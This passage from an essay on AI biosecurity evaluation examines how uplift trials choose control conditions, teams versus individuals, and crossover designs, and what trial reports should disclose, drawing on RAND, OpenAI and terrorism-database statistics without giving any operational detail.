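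## Which real-world comparison each design represents

A precise estimate is useful only if the trial compares options that someone has to choose between. The control condition represents someone different in each design, so each design suits a different decision.

| Control condition | Whose situation it resembles | A decision it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Internet-only red cell | A small group with mixed skills and no AI | Releasing a model that skilled groups could use |
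| Internet-only novice | A beginner working alone with search | Releasing a model that beginners could use alone |
| Internet-only expert | A trained biologist working alone with search | Releasing a model that lone experts could use |
| Crossover, search first | A person with only search who knows that AI comes next | Much the same as in a trial of individuals |
| Crossover, search after AI | A person who has just used AI and lost it | Withdrawing a model from people who already use it |

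No trial design matches a real-world comparison exactly. Active Site's internet-only novices could not post questions or send messages, whereas a real beginner without AI can phone a friend who studied biology. According to Paskov and colleagues, some uplift studies give the control group access to human experts. Such a trial compares AI with expert help, and would probably find less uplift than a trial comparing AI with search.

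Researchers usually treat the last row as a flaw in crossover designs, but it is the right comparison for a developer thinking of suspending accounts. The people affected have already used the model and will keep whatever they learned from it. (Many would also switch to another company's model, which no internet-only condition captures.)

### "Serious attackers work in groups"

One argument for team trials is that the people most likely to carry out a serious biological attack work in groups, and that a trial team resembles such a group more closely than one person does. If both claims are true, team trials give the more realistic estimate of what AI would add.

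OpenAI accepted part of this, acknowledging that groups had carried out some past biological attacks and saying it planned to study group work in future. It chose to study individuals because they had also carried out attacks and can be hard to identify. Members of a religious commune in Oregon carried out a biological attack in 1984, and the US Justice Department concluded that a single Army scientist had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

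In the broader record, groups appear more often than lone actors. *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors*, a report by START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, summarizes 458 events from 1990 to 2011 involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agents. START classed only 14% of the perpetrators as lone actors. In *An Army of One*, Ackerman and Pinson (2014) found that lone actors' plots and attacks had been cruder, smaller and less frequent than those of formal organizations, though they still considered lone actors a genuine threat.

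START's "lone actor" category also includes small cells with no ties to a larger organization. Three people planning by themselves, which is roughly what a red cell is, would be counted with individuals. The 14% figure therefore compares formal organizations with everyone else, and a trial designer can't use it to decide whether to test one person or three. The figure also covers all four kinds of weapon, so the share for biological events alone could be quite different.

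Other figures are less favorable to the argument. In START's data, 51% of events involving lone actors and independent cells became attacks, compared with 42% of those involving formal organizations. That gap may partly reflect which plots come to light, since a person who quietly abandons a plan leaves little evidence. The pattern also varies by ideology. Far-right cases have mostly involved lone actors, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Emerging Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Threats From Europe's Garage Extremists*.

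More seriously, nearly all of this evidence predates capable AI. Groups may dominate the record because one person rarely has all the necessary skills. If AI can supply some of the missing skills, more people could act alone, and past cases would be a poor guide to who needs studying. *Gauging the Threat* (Ackerman and Pinson, 2013) warned that technology could make lone attackers the biggest threat.

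Defenders of team trials can reply that, besides knowledge, a group has money, space and extra hands, which a chatbot can't supply. OpenAI concluded from its own study that attackers were more likely to be held back by a lack of laboratory access and expertise than by a lack of information. That reply has weakened since 2024 because newer models can replace some expertise, but they still can't provide a laboratory. More recent data may eventually help. Binder (2025) describes a database of 593 events from 1990 to 2024 and another on the education and experience of individual perpetrators, but only about two of those 35 years fall after the release of ChatGPT.

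The premise about resemblance is weaker than the one about history. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so, as Paskov and colleagues note, they rely on students, professionals or experts whose motives and constraints differ. That is a problem in any design, but a team trial also has to imitate the relationships between members. Real groups choose their own members, share a cause and can look for someone with a missing skill. RAND's cells were made up of colleagues and consultants with different deadlines and levels of commitment. A team trial matches the number of people in a real group, which is a good reason to run some, but it may not reproduce the relationships between them.

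### "AI matters most to people without collaborators"

The usual argument for testing individuals, which differs from OpenAI's, is that colleagues already provide some of what AI offers, so AI helps people who work alone the most. If a risk assessment should focus on the people AI helps most, it should test individuals.

The Procter & Gamble experiment is at best suggestive evidence that individuals and pairs gain different amounts from AI, since it could not rule out equal gains.

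Even if individuals gain more, their gain may matter less. Suppose 400 individuals and 20 groups attempt a difficult project, and AI raises an individual's chance of success from 1% to 2% and a group's from 20% to 22%. This doubles the individuals' chances and produces an average of four extra successes among them, compared with 0.4 among the groups. The two effects are equally important if a group's success has ten times the consequences of an individual's, and the groups' gain matters far more at a hundred times.

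A trial can estimate only the percentages in that example, not how many people would try or how much harm a success would do. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, makes a similar point in its plan for a working group on interpreting biological evaluations (NTI, 2026). NTI says that none of the tests it lists, which cover models, complete systems, safeguards and human performance, directly measures biological risk.

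Supporters of individual trials can answer that lone individuals far outnumber capable groups and are harder to detect, so even a small gain for each could matter. This is plausible, and OpenAI's point about detection supports it. But it depends on estimates of how many such individuals and groups exist, which the trial itself can't provide.

Individual trials may also miss AI's effect on what people choose to attempt, which is especially relevant to lone actors. Ackerman and Pinson found that lone actors and independent cells largely matched their ambitions to their capabilities. Someone who becomes more capable with AI might therefore attempt something harder, or attempt something when they otherwise wouldn't have. Uplift trials assign every participant a task, so they measure how well people do it but not whether they would have chosen it.

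A trial of lone novices represents only one kind of lone actor, but the argument also tends to equate "alone" with "novice". OpenAI's 50 biology experts worked alone too, and the scientist blamed for the 2001 letters was experienced.

### Carrying a result from teams to individuals, or back

RAND found no clear benefit from AI for teams with mixed skills. This doesn't imply that AI gives individuals no uplift. The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the inference would fail even if RAND had tested a thousand teams and measured an uplift of exactly zero.

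Suppose a plan for a routine laboratory project has three parts: methods, budget and schedule. A specialist gets their own part right 90% of the time, with or without AI. Anyone else gets that part right 30% of the time with search and 60% with AI. A team assigns each part to the relevant specialist, if it has one. The table shows what AI adds for four kinds of team or individual, assuming the parts succeed or fail independently.

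| Who writes the plan | Average share of parts right | All three parts right |
|---|---|---|
| Team with all three specialists | 90% → 90% (0) | 72.9% → 72.9% (0) |
| Team with two of the specialists | 70% → 80% (+10) | 24.3% → 48.6% (+24.3) |
| One specialist, alone | 50% → 70% (+20) | 8.1% → 32.4% (+24.3) |
| One novice, alone | 30% → 60% (+30) | 2.7% → 21.6% (+18.9) |

AI adds nothing to the complete team because the specialists already know everything it could tell them, but the same model doubles the share of parts that a lone novice gets right. Even a large, perfectly run trial of complete teams would show zero uplift, and a reader who applied that result to novices would wrongly conclude that AI doesn't help them.

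The table also shows why a gain for individuals doesn't carry over to teams. A developer that measured a 30-point uplift among novices could not assume that a complete team would gain anything, or that teams always gain less. If the plan works only when all three parts are right, a team that lacks one specialist gains more than a novice, because AI fills the team's only gap.

Discussion can also raise or lower a real team's score, so even someone who knew every member's individual uplift could not calculate the team's.

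To apply a result to a different unit, researchers need evidence on how uplift changes with the skills a team already has. RAND's extra cells provided some of this evidence because their members lacked some of the suggested skills, but all of these cells used AI. *Principles and Guidelines* warns against applying results from a sample of mostly novices to experts, whom AI may not help at all. Researchers should be just as cautious about applying results from people who work alone to people who have collaborators, or the reverse.

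### "A person is their own best control"

Crossover designs compare people with themselves, which removes lasting differences in ability. The argument that they are the fairest design also depends on assuming that AI is the only difference between the two conditions once practice effects cancel out, and that the search session shows how the person would perform without AI.

In a crossover trial, carryover can break the assumption that only AI differs between the sessions. Even when carryover is equal in both orders and leaves the estimate unbiased, it is doubtful that the search session represents working without AI. Half of the search scores come from people who have recently watched a model do a similar task, and they are the wrong controls for a trial meant to show what happens when people never get a model.

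A supporter of crossovers can reply that controls in parallel-group trials are also in an unnatural state, because they can tell that they don't have the chatbot. *Principles and Guidelines* describes two ways this can distort a result. In "resentful demoralization", people without AI get discouraged and try less hard, which makes AI look more useful. In "compensatory rivalry", they work harder to prove they can manage without it, which makes AI look less useful. Everyone in a crossover gets a turn with AI, which may reduce both reactions, although people who have just lost it may be even more resentful.

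This reply shows that parallel-group trials have problems of their own, but it does not justify using a crossover for long tasks. Crossovers are probably fairest for short, unrelated questions, where answering one helps little with the next. For a plan that takes a day or a month, a separate group that has never seen AI do the task better represents how people would perform without the model.

### Control participants who use AI every day

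People who don't use AI are getting harder to find. Even OpenAI's trial, published in January 2024, included many students who used it every day. Daily users assigned to internet search alone resemble crossover participants who have just lost access to AI, except that they have lost a tool they use habitually and may not have seen a model do the trial's task.

When AI is unavailable, people who regularly use it may search differently from people who never relied on it. They might type long questions as if into a chatbot, open fewer pages or stop at the first plausible answer. OpenAI noticed that people with GPT-4 visited fewer web pages per question than people without it, so regular users may be getting less practice at searching. No biology trial appears to have measured whether this makes them worse at searching without AI.

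In the 36-person example, people average 50 points with search and 60 with AI. If daily AI users are out of practice with search and average only 46 with it, their uplift is 14 points instead of 10. Random assignment guarantees a fair comparison between people who have AI today and similar people who have just had to stop using it, but it doesn't remove the extra 4 points, because both arms contain the same mix of habits.

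The 14-point figure estimates what today's users would lose if AI disappeared tomorrow, while the 10-point figure is closer to what AI has added since people worked without it. If daily users regained their search skills after a few weeks, the loss from a lasting withdrawal would also be closer to 10 points. Poor search habits should therefore distort a three-hour test more than an eight-week trial, which gives people time to relearn.

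A control arm with "2023 level online resources" can only partly recreate the conditions of 2023. Researchers can block AI summaries and chatbots, but they can't give participants the habits people had then.

Familiarity also affects the AI arm. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, and more after six months of learning to use it. OpenAI found no effect of earlier use on accuracy, but its groups were too small for that to be strong evidence.

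*Principles and Guidelines* recommends measuring participants' experience with AI before randomization and randomizing within levels of experience. This balances experience across the arms and lets a large trial report uplift separately for daily users and others. However, comparing the two results would not show the effect of daily use, because daily users may also be younger or more comfortable with technology. Organizers could teach both arms to search well before the trial starts, much as Active Site taught both arms to use AI. That would reduce the problem of lost practice, but it could make the controls better at searching than the people they represent.

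*Cyborg evals*, an online essay about software engineering, argues that engineers have become so used to AI that their performance in 2026 can't be compared with their performance in 2024. It proposes dropping the comparison with unaided people and instead comparing people who use current models with people who use the next generation. METR's pilot with two Claude models took the same approach.

The drawback is that small steps can add up unnoticed. If each of five new models raises people's scores by 4 points over the previous one, each trial finds only a small difference, but scores end up 20 points higher. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this the "boiling frog" problem. Paskov and colleagues therefore distinguish the control group in a study from the baseline, the reference point for comparing results over time. A trial of two new models could still report how far both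 are from a fixed baseline, such as the scores of an earlier internet-only arm on the same task.

### What trial reports should state

Readers can judge which comparison a trial made only if its report describes the participants, the control condition, the unit and any contact between participants. Two sets of recommendations cover much of this, but neither covers all of it.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 formal criteria, written for benchmark tests of models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares recent model reports with the standard, describes its scope in the same way. Under one basic criterion that is also relevant to uplift trials, developers should state which actors they are worried about, such as novices, experts, individuals or small groups. If a developer names small groups but tests people one at a time, the fuller version of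 the criterion would require it to disclose the mismatch if this is a major limitation.

The 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* exclude randomized trials with people, but an appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. *Principles and Guidelines* says that STREAM excludes such trials, which is true only of the criteria. The appendix recommends that researchers explain what they mean by "novice", how they recruited participants and what they did to prevent contamination, and that they describe any notable cases of contamination.

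According to the appendix, recruiting everyone from one organization is also a risk, since people who know each other may share information. Sharing is a problem when the aim is to measure individual performance, but within a team it is part of what the trial is testing. Shared equipment is another risk described in the appendix. If one participant contaminates a laboratory hood, the next person's samples may fail too, even if the two never communicate.

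Paskov and colleagues report that researchers can count some of these breaches by offering an "amnesty" after the study, letting participants admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Researchers can then exclude the affected data or show how much it changes the result.

*Principles and Guidelines* offers a template for stating a trial's main finding. It has blanks for the population and task, the type of AI access, the size of the effect with its confidence interval, the outcome, the counterfactual and the study period, followed by a statement that applying the result more widely requires further evidence. For Active Site's trial, the first part might read:

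In an eight-week trial, 153 novices doing laboratory biology were assigned to either mid-2025 AI models or the internet alone. Assignment to AI changed the share who completed three core tasks by an estimated −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9.9 to 6.9).

The template works well here because the person is both the unit of randomization and the unit of analysis. But it has no blank for the unit, so someone summarizing RAND's trial could write "among 45 researchers" and appear to have followed it. It also has no blank for contact between participants. The paper addresses both elsewhere by advising researchers to choose a unit of randomization that fits how participants influence one another and to monitor who actually uses AI. Its guideline on describing the population mentions expertise and experience with AI, but not whether people have collaborators.

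Adding the unit and the permitted contact makes RAND's result much harder to misread:

One trial randomly assigned 12 three-person teams of researchers with mixed skills to either one of two AI models from summer 2023 or the internet alone. Each team wrote a joint plan over seven weeks, and members could confer only within their team. Assignment to an AI model changed the plan's viability by an estimated −0.22 points (95% confidence interval −1.25 to 0.80) compared with the internet alone.

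The phrase about conferring is accurate only if the cells did not talk to one another, which a trial report should confirm.
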